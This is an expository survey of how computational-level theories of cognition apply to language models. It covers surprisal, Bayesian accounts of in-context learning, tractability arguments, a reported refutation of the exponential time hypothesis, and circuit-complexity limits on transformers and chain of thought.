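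Surprisal theory, a disputed account of reading, says that the effort of reading a word grows with its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Since the formula has no term for grammar or any other mental representation, supporters call the theory "representation-agnostic" and place it at the computational level. Psychologists have tested it with probabilities from dozens or even hundreds of language models, often treating the models as interchangeable.

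*Surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) objects that choosing a model means choosing an implementation. The paper compares three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, by converting the contents of each layer into provisional guesses about the next word. GPT-2 and Pythia produced very similar final probabilities (correlation 0.92) but reached them differently. GPT-2's guesses were mostly words from the start, while Pythia's early guesses were mostly fragments of code and punctuation, which words gradually replaced. RoBERTa's guesses began as words, became fragments in the middle layers and then returned to words.

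These differences alone are only a minor problem for a computational-level theory, because it doesn't specify how a system reaches its answer, and multiple realisability allows two systems to reach the same answer by different routes. A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't define a function until someone supplies the probabilities. Most language models assign probabilities to pieces of words, while people read whole words, so researchers have to choose what counts as the next item. The models also match people only roughly. Their correlation with how often people completed a sentence with a given word was at most 0.452.

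Buxó-Lugo and colleagues note that in May 2025, the maintainers of a popular collection of reading times announced that they had paired the times with the wrong words, off by one position. More than 120 papers had cited the collection, and surprisal had seemed to predict its reading times well. If the theory concerns the effort of reading the current word, it is odd that nobody noticed the times belonged to neighbouring words.

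### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. One popular computational-level description is that the model performs Bayesian inference, a view that *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) defends. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence comes in. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown and every bias is equally likely at first, then after k heads in n flips the learner's probability of heads on the next flip is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 2/3.

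The order of the flips doesn't appear in this formula. Statisticians call data exchangeable if every order of the same observations is equally probable, and a Bayesian who regards the data as exchangeable must make the same prediction whatever the order. Conversely, a theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that, under mild conditions, any system that treats sequences of every length as exchangeable makes the same predictions as some Bayesian learner.

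A transformer, by contrast, receives a positional encoding for each token, so the same examples in a new order are a different input. Some weights can still make it ignore order. For example, a network that gives every token equal attention gets the same average in any order. But training on ordinary text favors weights that use order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things. The Bayesian description therefore conflicts with what training on text tends to produce, and the severity of the conflict has to be measured.

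Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability called the martingale property. A learner's prediction for the next observation should equal its prediction for a later one, averaged over everything that might happen in between:

p(Z_{n+1} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) = p(Z_{n+k} = z | Z_1, …, Z_n) for every k ≥ 1.

In the coin example, the learner gives heads a probability of 2/3. Adding an imagined head to its data raises that probability to 9/13, and adding an imagined tail lowers it to 8/13. The average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is (2/3 × 9/13) + (1/3 × 8/13) = 2/3. Imagined data contains no new information, so it shouldn't change the average prediction. Falck and colleagues use the term "introspective hallucinations" for cases where a model's average prediction changes after it generates its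 own data.

Falck and colleagues gave six models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 simulated coin flips, had them generate more, and checked whether the results fell within the 95% intervals of an exact Bayesian model. When the models generated 25 flips, most of the results did, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 flips, the results fell outside the intervals more often. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the Bayesian pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from it on a made-up medical task written in ordinary language. They concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

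Falck and colleagues argue that unusual prior beliefs would not explain the results, because with this much data the prior hardly matters. Changing it in the coin test moved the intervals by only about 0.0001. A stronger defence of the Bayesian description is that small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues kept the sequences short and removed outliers for this reason, but the problem still weakens the evidence from the 100-flip test more than the evidence from the other two tests.

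In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same violation in a more typical use of a language model. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. First showing it five independently drawn answers removed most of the drift. Stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't guarantee it, so the model may still not be Bayesian after the averages settle.

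### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact Bayesian learners and ask how much the departures worsen their predictions. They measure a prediction's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 50%, and a network gives 40% when it sees the examples in one order and 60% when it sees them in another. The two answers average to 50%, but either one alone has a loss about 0.03 bits per flip higher than the Bayesian answer's loss of 1 bit.

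They prove a general version of this. Let b be the Bayesian prediction, q_g the network's prediction for order g, and q̄ the average of its predictions over all orders. KL(b‖q) stands for the expected extra cost of predicting with q when b is right. Then

average over g of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J, where J ≥ 0.

J is the number of bits lost by seeing the examples in only one order. In the coin example, KL(b‖q̄) is zero and J accounts for all 0.03 bits.

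After 256 examples, the excess loss for two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, was 0.020 and 0.011 bits when there were two possible outcomes, and 0.039 and 0.022 bits when there were four. These numbers are small, but by that point predicting from the raw frequencies of the outcomes gives almost the same results as Bayesian inference. Chlon and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the two methods on shorter prompts. With four possible outcomes and only four examples, the smaller model's averaged predictions were 0.12 bits from the Bayesian ones and about 0.88 bits from the raw frequencies. Raw frequencies are a weak comparison, because they give zero probability to any outcome that hasn't occurred yet. Adding one to every count fixes that. The resulting rule is also Bayesian, with a different prior, and the model was about as close to it as to the Bayesian reference used by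 Chlon and colleagues.

Their experiments also trace the order effects to the positional encodings. They restarted the position numbers at the beginning of each example without changing the smaller model's weights. Its predictions then varied about 21 times less with the order of the examples, but became slightly worse, probably because the model had learned to work with normal positions. On a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the average loss from 0.12 to 0.66. They also trained small transformers from scratch on coin flips. Without positional encodings, order had no effect on these models apart from rounding errors. With encodings, the variation due to order was still no more than about one part in a million.

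That last result and two other papers suggest that the training data matter as well as the encodings. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a transformer trained specifically to imitate Bayesian inference. Its predictions hardly changed when the researchers shuffled its 20 examples. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), researchers trained language models further on data from psychology experiments. The models came to ignore order in a task where each trial was independent, but remained sensitive to order in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

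The defence relies on q̄ being nearly Bayesian, but users get q̄ only if they run the model on many orders and average the results. A user who runs it once gets 40% or 60%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this makes little difference. Across random orders of the examples, the probability of the correct answer typically varied by about 1.6 percentage points, and averaging over 16 orders raised accuracy only from 69.9% to 70.1%. Order could matter more in the case Falck and colleagues imagine, where a drug company uses a model to fill in the results of patients it hasn't yet observed and then decides whether to stop the trial. The decision could depend on which patient the model fills in first.

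In all these tests, the model makes predictions without working anything out in writing. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models hypotheses, prior probabilities and evidence, and asked for updated probabilities. Without reasoning first, the models gave answers that were far from the correct Bayesian ones after only a few experiments. When they could reason first, they set up Bayes' rule correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic slips. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B's updates in a version of Twenty Questions stayed mostly consistent with the correct ones for up to ten experiments. The competence argument is much stronger here than for a single pass, because the weights were the same and the only change was that the model could reason before answering.

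## Capacities that no feasible machine could have

According to the competence argument, a machine can have a capacity even if it sometimes fails for lack of memory or time. The argument doesn't apply if every machine would fail even with as much memory and time as anyone could realistically provide. The most general check on a capacity claim is therefore on the function alone, regardless of the network. It is to determine whether any procedure computes the function at all, and whether any does so with resources that a physical machine could have.

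Suppose a company claims that its coding assistant can tell, for any program, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve, so the claim is false whatever the assistant's architecture. Applying this result to the assistant relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which *Logic and Complexity in Cognitive Science* describes as the view that all mechanical problem-solving is equivalent to computation by a Turing machine. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "mechanical" is an informal notion, but nobody has found a counterexample. If the company claimed only that its assistant can tell whether a program stops within a million steps, the claim would pass this part of the check, because the assistant could run the program for that many steps. Most capacities people attribute to models also pass this part, but the second part is harder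 to pass.

### The tractable cognition thesis

The second part depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the input. A procedure runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of size n, it takes at most about n^c steps for some fixed number c. If c = 3 and n = 100, n^c is a million steps. A procedure that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30 steps for n = 100, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Complexity theorists usually call a function tractable if some polynomial-time procedure computes it.

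Satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard example of a function that seems to have no polynomial-time procedure. The input is a list of clauses, such as "a or not b" and "b or c or not d". The output is "yes" if the letters can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. SAT is NP-hard, which means a polynomial-time procedure for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If P ≠ NP, SAT has no such procedure.

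Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, recount how Christopher Cherniak rejected the theory of ideal rationality in 1986. Ideally rational people would make all the appropriate sound inferences from their beliefs, so they could solve problems in logic that are intractable or even uncomputable. Cherniak concluded that people don't have this capacity. Marcello Frixione argued in 2001 that the theory can't be defended by saying it describes competence and leaves speed to performance, because intractability affects every machine and so limits which competences can exist.

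Iris van Rooij generalized this into the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that only tractably computable functions describe cognitive systems. Van Rooij's dissertation, *Tractable cognition*, considers two versions. The first, the P-Cognition thesis, equates "tractable" with "computable in polynomial time". In a 2008 article, van Rooij argued that this version may be too strict and could exclude true theories. Neural networks are also finite systems. *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence* (Besold and Robere, 2013) discusses the thesis in connection with AI.

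### Functions that are easy when one number is small

The less strict version of the thesis uses fixed-parameter tractability. A function is fixed-parameter tractable for a parameter k if some procedure computes it in at most g(k) × n^c steps, where n is the input size, c is a constant, and g depends only on k. The number of steps may grow very quickly with k, but while k stays small, it grows only polynomially with n.

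For example, take someone who has n beliefs, some pairs of which contradict each other, and wants to restore consistency by giving up as few beliefs as possible. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover, and it is NP-hard. With 100 beliefs, there are 2^100 sets of beliefs to consider giving up. But if we only want to know whether giving up k beliefs is enough, we can start with any contradictory pair. At least one of the two beliefs has to go, so there are two options. For each option, we look for another contradictory pair among the remaining beliefs, again with two options, and we stop after k removals.

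This search visits at most 2^(k+1) − 1 points and scans up to 4,950 pairs of beliefs at each one. For k = 10, that makes about ten million steps, which take a hundredth of a second at a billion steps per second. For k = 50, the search would take about 350 years.

A small parameter doesn't always help this much. Suppose we want to find k people at a party who all know one another. The simple method checks every group of k people, and a party of 100 has 17 trillion groups of ten. For a party of n people, the work grows roughly as n^k, so it increases quickly with the size of the party even when k is modest.

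Todd Wareham, van Rooij and others used this kind of analysis to identify which features of the input make a theory intractable. *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models*, by van Rooij, Evans and colleagues, uses the example of a well-known theory that treats analogy as matching the structure of one domain to that of another. The matching problem is NP-hard, but restricting the inputs may make it tractable. Defending a theory in this way also requires showing that people mostly encounter inputs on which the parameter is small. The evidence for that is mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases in which the polynomial-time version of the thesis fails and the fixed-parameter version succeeds, but also a case of social reasoning in which the problems people find hard aren't the ones that complexity theory classes as hard.

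The restriction is easier to test in a neural network. A tester can keep the number of beliefs at 100 and raise k, the number that must be removed. If the network's accuracy drops sharply as k rises, the claim should cover only small values of k.

### The approximation escape

Researchers also often respond to intractability by keeping the intractable function f and adding that the system only approximates it, using a heuristic, which is a fast procedure that sometimes gives a wrong answer. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham reply that a heuristic H exactly computes its own function, f_H, which differs from f on some inputs. On those inputs, the computational-level description predicts one answer and the description of the algorithm another, so any result that confirms one counts against the other. Researchers can remove the inconsistency by replacing f with f_H, but then they have to specify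 f_H and check whether it is tractable.

In the example of contradictory beliefs, one fast heuristic is to give up both members of any contradictory pair and repeat until no contradictions remain. At least one member of each pair has to go, so the heuristic gives up at most twice as many beliefs as necessary. If belief A contradicts B, C and D, giving up A is enough, but the heuristic might give up both A and B. A system that works like this has a different capacity from one that gives up as few beliefs as possible, and a tester can distinguish the two by counting the beliefs given up.

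Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham consider several defences of the original claim, including that the heuristic rarely fails. If it failed on only a finite number of inputs, we could put the right answers to those inputs in a lookup table and get a fast, exact procedure, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. So it must fail on infinitely many inputs. This doesn't rule out a low error rate, because a heuristic could fail on infinitely many inputs and still be right on 99.9% of inputs of every length. The claim would still hold if its author had included the error rate from the start.

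Another defence is that the heuristic's answers are always close to the right one. If they never differed from the best answer on more than three of 100 beliefs, we could check all 166,751 possible answers within that distance of the heuristic's answer and keep the best. That would again be a fast, exact procedure. The proof works for any fixed distance and for many NP-hard functions, but a fast procedure may still be able to approximate f on a different measure of closeness. For example, the heuristic that gives up both beliefs never gives up more than twice the smallest possible number, even though the set it gives up may be very different from the best set.

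A third defence supposes that the mind has a toolbox of heuristics, at least one of which is right on any given input. But the mind would also need to pick the right answer from those the heuristics produce. If it could do this quickly, the toolbox as a whole would be a fast, exact procedure.

Lowering the standard to "good enough" doesn't guarantee tractability either. Suppose the task is to make at least λ clauses of a SAT problem true, where the person chooses λ. Since λ can equal the total number of clauses, this task includes SAT and is no easier in general. SAT is tractable if each clause has at most two letters, but making as many of these clauses true as possible is still NP-hard. Intuition is a poor guide here, and van Rooij, Wright and Wareham recommend proving any claim that a revised theory is tractable.

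Some theorists answer that evolution has given people heuristics that suit their environment. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) object that this only moves the intractability to evolution, which has to find the heuristics. Training plays the same role for a neural network, so a similar objection might apply to learning.

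### Whether a machine can learn human behaviour from data

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that it does. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs of a situation and a human behaviour, drawn from a distribution D. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program A, no larger than some limit K, that behaves slightly more like a human than chance would:

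Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that a human might display in s. The margin ε(n) only has to be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. For example, if half of all behaviours would be human-like, n is 100, and the margin is 1/n², a score of 50.01% is enough. Dr. Ingenia needs to succeed only with non-negligible probability.

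The proof that no fast method can do this goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a source produces strings with labels of 0 or 1. Someone promises that either a small, efficient program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable.
2. Suppose that a fast learning method M could solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
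3. We could then run M on examples from Hirahara's source and test the resulting program on new examples. After enough repetitions, a program that did better than chance would show that the labels were predictable, and the lack of one would show that they weren't.
4. This would be a fast way to solve an intractable problem, so M doesn't exist.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future will be a "decoy" that fails to match human behaviour even approximately. They extend the conclusion to individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception.

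Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in the third step. Hirahara's source can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from, and it need not resemble human behaviour. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on Hirahara's examples, so its existence wouldn't solve Hirahara's problem. The proof works if M has to learn from every such distribution, but then it shows only that some tractable functions can't be learned from examples, which theorists already knew.

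Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, because the mathematics doesn't change when the photographs' labels replace human behaviour. Yet neural networks have learned to classify these photographs. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Real learning methods succeed partly because their built-in assumptions suit the data, as those of convolutional networks suit images. A method that learns one function well can do badly on another, as gradient descent often does on PARITY.

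One might repair the proof by showing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. With pen and paper, people can carry out algorithms whose outputs look random, such as cryptographic hash functions. Guerzhoy replies that people who do this write down intermediate steps, and a learner that sees the steps may have a much easier problem. They also mostly follow published algorithms, so the training data could include the code. Without the steps or the code, one could certainly construct an unlearnable set of examples, but learning from them would be like learning to predict messages encrypted with a secret key. This seems to me a good reply to the proposed repair, but it doesn't prove that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does.

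Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something astronomically improbable happened. A third possibility, which follows from Guerzhoy's earlier paper, is that evolution faced an easy instance of a problem that is hard in general. P ≠ NP could then still be true, but this wouldn't support the case against AI, because engineers may face an easy instance too.

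Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues also predicted that AI systems would fail to meet even the low standard of beating chance. The models of late 2026 don't fit this prediction, because they usually give sensible answers to questions, and a random string of words is almost never a sensible answer. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture about SAT that complexity theorists had relied on since 1999. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, dismiss rising benchmark scores because the test questions may have leaked into the training data, the tests may be flawed, and companies may optimise for them. These objections don't explain how a model could find a proof that nobody had written. Their own argument against human-level AI, which doesn't depend on Dr. Ingenia's problem, is that no model can capture the behaviour of systems as complex as human beings.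 But a machine can prove a theorem without modelling a whole human being.

A defender of the 2024 paper could reply that a system that proves such theorems isn't human-like, since hardly any human could prove them. That may be true, but this standard is much stricter than beating chance, and the proof doesn't cover it. The theorem still holds for learning from arbitrary distributions, but it gives no reason to think that a network trained on human data can't acquire a particular human capacity.

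### What the refutation of SETH changed

The conjecture disproved in October 2026 was the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). It holds that, for some fixed c > 0, every procedure for 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three letters per clause, needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is now the number of letters. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) holds that for every ε > 0 there is a clause length k at which no procedure solves the problem in 2^((1−ε)n) steps. Roughly, this means that no procedure is much faster than trying every possibility once the clauses are long enough.

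Researchers have used SETH to derive limits on language models. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the computation. Engineers have designed faster alternatives, such as Mamba, whose running time grows almost in proportion to the length. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, proved that if SETH is true, no subquadratic model can always find the most similar or the least similar pair among n documents. A subquadratic model is one whose running time is at most about n^(2−ε) for some ε > 0.

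In their version of the task, each document is a list of ones and zeros showing which of certain key words it contains. The similarity of two documents is the number of key words they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number of key words in each. If one document contains "tax" and "court" and another contains only "tax", their similarity is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Alman and Yu also showed that a single attention unit, with a feed-forward network before and after it, can tell whether any pair's similarity is above or below a given value. Their limit applies to every subquadratic system, whatever its design, including one that uses a chain of thought, unless the chain is long enough to make the total running time quadratic.

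The refutation removed the assumption behind this result. Lance Fortnow describes it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. The OpenAI procedure solves SAT with clauses of any fixed length in about 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps, which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic published its own refutation, and other researchers soon posted simpler ones. A month later, Cook (2026) reported another simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

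Alman and Yu's theorem still correctly states what follows from SETH, but since SETH is false, the theorem no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. The same is true of a result in Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022), *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention*, that computing attention itself takes quadratic time unless SETH is false. As Fortnow points out, however, the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true even though both hypotheses are false.

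Another argument may be available in this case, starting from the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two collections of n lists of ones and zeros, the problem is to determine whether there is a pair of lists, one from each collection, that never have a one in the same place. The orthogonal vectors conjecture, as stated in *New and Improved Concrete Lower Bounds for Orthogonal Vectors* (2026), is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no procedure solves the problem in O(n^(2−ε)) steps for lists of length c log n.

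SETH implies this conjecture, by an argument that turns a SAT problem into an orthogonal vectors problem. For example, the letters of a 40-letter SAT problem can be split into two groups of 20, each with 2^20, or about a million, possible settings. Each setting gets a list with one entry per clause, which is 0 if the setting already makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't. Two settings, one from each group, together make every clause true exactly when their lists never both have a 1 in the same place. Checking every such pair takes about 2^40 comparisons, the same as trying every setting of the 40 letters, so a subquadratic procedure for orthogonal vectors would give a faster procedure for SAT. The argument doesn't work in reverse, so refuting SETH with a faster procedure for SAT would leave the conjecture undecided.

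The part of Alman and Yu's result about finding the least similar pair follows directly from the conjecture. Two documents that share no key words have a similarity of 0, the lowest possible. Anyone who could quickly find the least similar pair, with one document from each of two collections, could check whether its similarity was 0 and so quickly solve the orthogonal vectors problem. The argument for the most similar pair is longer, and someone would have to check that every step works without SETH. There is some reason to expect that it does, since *Faster Algorithms for Average-Case Orthogonal Vectors and Closest Pair Problems* (2024) notes that most hardness results based on SETH start from orthogonal vectors. The proofs by Duman Keles and colleagues also start there.

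The conjecture is now less secure, because SETH was an important reason to believe it. The same 2024 paper describes a procedure that beats n² for lists of length c log n, but by a margin that shrinks as c grows, which is consistent with the conjecture. Nobody has found a better procedure, which is evidence for the conjecture, but people had the same kind of evidence for SETH.

The refutation changes very little for inputs of realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the OpenAI procedure amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 letters or clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such an input. Alman and Yu's limit also applied only to sufficiently large inputs. With a million documents, a procedure that takes n^1.9 steps does about a quarter of the work of one that takes n², so a subquadratic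 model might need only modest extra computation to do the same task.

The refutation also doesn't affect conclusions that rest on P ≠ NP, such as those of van Rooij, Wright and Wareham. Fortnow notes that the new procedure gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many letters. But P ≠ NP is still unproved, and so is the separation of TC0 from NC1, which some arguments about what a transformer can compute depend on.

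## Checking a capacity against the architecture

A network with a fixed number of layers may be unable to compute a function that a laptop computes easily. A laptop computes PARITY in one step per bit. A network with 24 layers takes 24 steps in a forward pass however long the string is, although it works on all the tokens at once in each step. Boolean circuits also do a lot in parallel and little in sequence, so theorists compare transformers with them to find out what transformers can compute.

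### Three classes of circuit

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one output bit from some input bits. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from the input to the answer. Since a circuit takes inputs of only one length, theorists study families with one circuit for each length N. In the classes below, each circuit has at most N^c gates, for some constant c. These are the uniform versions of the classes, in which a single procedure generates every circuit in the family.

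AC0 circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates and have a depth that doesn't grow with N. An AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. To check whether a string contains two ones in a row, such a circuit needs only one AND gate for each pair of neighbouring bits and one OR gate to combine the results. The obvious circuit for PARITY has an AND gate for every string with an odd number of ones, which makes 8 AND gates for 4 bits and about 550 billion for 40 bits. In the early 1980s, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that at any fixed depth, the number of gates PARITY needs eventually outgrows every polynomial in N.

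TC0 circuits also have threshold gates, which switch on if at least a certain number of their inputs are on. For PARITY on four bits, four threshold gates can test for at least one, two, three and four ones. The number of ones is odd if the first gate is on and the second off, or if the third is on and the fourth off. The string 1011 switches on the first three gates but not the fourth, so its parity is odd. The same method for 40 bits takes 40 threshold gates and a few dozen others. PARITY is therefore in TC0, although it is not in AC0.

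NC1 circuits have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow as the logarithm of N. To compute PARITY, a first row of small subcircuits finds the parity of each pair of bits, the next row combines pairs into fours, and so on, which takes 6 rows for 40 bits and 20 rows for a million. NC1 contains everything in TC0, because these circuits can also count, but nobody knows whether it contains anything more. A good candidate for a problem in NC1 but not TC0 is evaluating a Boolean formula such as ((1 and 0) or (1 and 1)) and 1. If TC0 circuits could either evaluate every such formula or track five objects as they swap places, they could compute everything in NC1.

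### Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

A single forward pass of a transformer computes only functions in TC0, provided that the number of layers is fixed and the network stores each number in about log N bits, where N is the number of input tokens. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 10 bits, since 2^10 is about 1,000. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the proofs, which turn a transformer into a circuit one part at a time.

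Much of the arithmetic in a transformer, such as multiplying two numbers, involves only a few numbers at once. Two 10-bit numbers have 20 bits in total, so a table of about a million rows covers every possible product, and a circuit of AND and OR gates can implement the table in two or three levels. If each number can take about N values, the table has about N² rows. Lookup tables work here because each entry depends on so few bits, but for long strings they would be far too large.

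Attention also adds up information from all the tokens, and the circuit needs threshold gates to do this. Suppose it has to add 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The total is at most 1,023,000, so the circuit can have one threshold gate for each possible total v, which switches on if the sum is at least v. A bit worth 8 is counted eight times by connecting it to each gate with eight wires. The sum is the largest v whose gate is on, and a few more levels of gates convert it to binary. The circuit is very large, but adding more numbers does not make it deeper.

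An attention head needs only a fixed number of these operations in sequence. It scores pairs of tokens, exponentiates the scores, divides each result by their sum to get weights, and uses the weights to add up the tokens' value vectors. The feed-forward step then does arithmetic on each token's vector separately. If each layer takes 30 levels of gates, 24 layers take 720 levels, regardless of input length. The number of gates grows only polynomially with N, so the whole pass is in TC0.

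Michael Hahn proved an early limit of this kind in 2020, showing that transformers can't compute PARITY at every length if each attention head attends to only one token. Two years later, Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank showed that such transformers compute only functions in AC0. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved the TC0 limit for ordinary attention with log N bits. When Lena Strobl and colleagues surveyed the field in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2024), the results were hard to reconcile because slightly different definitions of a transformer led to different answers.

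### How precision and depth change the answer

Svete and colleagues reconcile many of these results by adding padding, the filler symbols that give a transformer room for more parallel work. With a polynomial amount of padding, they can say exactly which functions a transformer computes:

| | Fixed number of bits per number | Bits growing as log N |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of layers | AC0 | TC0 |
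| Block of layers repeated about log N times | AC1 | TC1 |
| Block of layers repeated about (log N)^d times | AC^d | TC^d |

AC^d and TC^d circuits have the same gates as AC0 and TC0 circuits, but their depth may grow as (log N)^d.

Padding makes the match exact because each filler symbol can compute one gate. Positional encodings identify the gates that supply its inputs, attention fetches their values, and the feed-forward step computes the output. A circuit with N³ gates needs about N³ fillers, or a million for an input of only 100 tokens. An ordinary transformer lacks these extra positions, and Svete and colleagues conjecture that it can't compute everything in these classes. TC0 is therefore an upper limit for an ordinary transformer, which can't compute any function outside TC0 in one pass and may be unable to compute some functions inside it.

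Precision matters because a network with too few bits can't count without limit, even if its width grows polynomially with N. Using more than log N bits adds nothing. Only the numbers that the network computes as it runs need this precision, so the weights can have low precision. Someone checking a model with 8-bit weights should therefore find out the format of its intermediate results before putting the model in the left-hand column.

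It makes no difference whether attention uses softmax, as most real models do, or averages over the highest-scoring tokens. But it matters if attention picks just one token, because the network then never adds anything up. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that this design stays within AC0 at any precision.

Repeating a network's layers, or looping, makes it deeper without adding weights. For instance, a looped network can determine which points in a graph are connected by doubling the distance it has covered with each repetition, so 10 repetitions are enough for about 1,000 points. A padded network that repeats its layers about log N times can also evaluate every Boolean formula, even at fixed precision, because AC1 contains NC1.

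This works only if the number of repetitions grows with the input. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys language models that reuse layers, such as Huginn, which has a repeating core of four layers. In one experiment it describes, a 12-layer block applied twice scored higher than an ordinary 24-layer network on mathematical word problems, by 34.3 to 29.3, although it was slightly worse at predicting text. The higher score must have come from training rather than greater expressivity, because the ordinary network could compute any function the looped one can if its two halves had the same weights.

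State-space models, a family that includes Mamba, seem to be deep in a different way, since they update a stored state at every token. In a simple version, the state after token t is h_t = a_t·h_{t−1} + x_t, where a_t and x_t depend on the token. Starting from zero, the state after three tokens is

h_3 = a_3·a_2·x_1 + a_3·x_2 + x_3,

which is a sum of products. TC0 circuits can compute long products as well as long sums, so they can work out h_3 or h_3000 without going through the states in between. Merrill, Jackson Petty and Sabharwal used this in 2024, in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, to show that Mamba and similar models are limited to TC0 just as transformers are. The limit no longer applies if the update is non-linear, or if each a_t is a matrix that depends on the token and can mix the parts of the state freely. Multiplying a long list of small matrices can be as hard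 as anything in NC1.

### What a chain of thought adds

A model that writes a chain of thought runs a new forward pass for every token, so the result of the check depends on how many tokens the model may write before it answers.

Letting a transformer write about log N intermediate tokens for an input of N tokens doesn't help it much. Suppose the input has 1,024 tokens and the model may write 10 intermediate bits. There are only 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can check every bit of every chain in parallel to see whether the model would have written it after the bits before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs the answer that follows from it. A larger vocabulary allows more chains, but their number is still polynomial in N. A transformer with log N bits of precision therefore remains in TC0, and one with fixed precision remains in AC0.

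A chain about as long as the input is far more useful. To compute PARITY, the model can write the parity of the bits so far, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1 for the string 1011. Each pass needs only the last token written and the next input bit. A polynomial-size circuit could not check all 2^N possible chains of this kind. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a linear number of tokens is enough for any task that a machine with fixed memory could do while reading the input once from left to right. Their proof requires a small change to how the network normalises its numbers.

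With polynomially many tokens, transformers of this kind compute exactly the functions that a computer can compute in polynomial time. They do this by simulating a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network has no tape, so each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. If the machine starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and then left, the network adds up the moves to determine that the machine is at cell 1. It then retrieves the symbol the machine wrote on its previous visit to that cell.

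The table compares the verdicts for two functions. The "possible" entries for a single pass and for looping assume padding.

| System | PARITY | Evaluating any Boolean formula |
|---|---|---|
| One pass or a chain of about log N tokens, fixed precision | Impossible | Impossible |
| One pass or a chain of about log N tokens, log N bits | Possible | Impossible unless TC0 = NC1 |
| Layers repeated about log N times | Possible | Possible |
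| Chain of about N tokens, log N bits | Possible | Possible |

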